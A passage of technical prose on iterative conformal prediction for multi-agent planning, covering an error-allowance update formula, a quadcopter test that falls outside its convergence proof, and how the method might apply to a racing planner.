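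The new plan depends on $r_{\text{new}}$, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also derive a formula that needs only the measured error $q$, the old allowance and a feedback gain $\kappa$. If $q$ is below the old allowance, the new allowance is $(q + \kappa\, r_{\text{old}})/(1+\kappa)$. In a test with quadcopters, the old allowance was 8 m, the measured error was about 1.31 m and $\kappa$ was 0.6, which gives a new allowance of 3.82 m. Later rounds reduced it to about 1 m. Their convergence proof requires $\kappa$ below 1/3, so it does not cover this test. The test also provides little evidence about collision safety, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions and even the simpler methods had none.

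Convergence alone would not be enough. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that some iterative methods guarantee eventual convergence, but not that the allowance is large enough after each update.

The racing surrogate already predicts some of the other car's reaction, so an engineer could use its validation error to set a first budget. Its errors may still be larger for the plans the solver chooses, so the engineer would have to measure them again with the planner driving against real opponents, and repeat this whenever the planner changed. Setting the reaction limit $\beta$ would also require data, from scripted trials like those for a response map.
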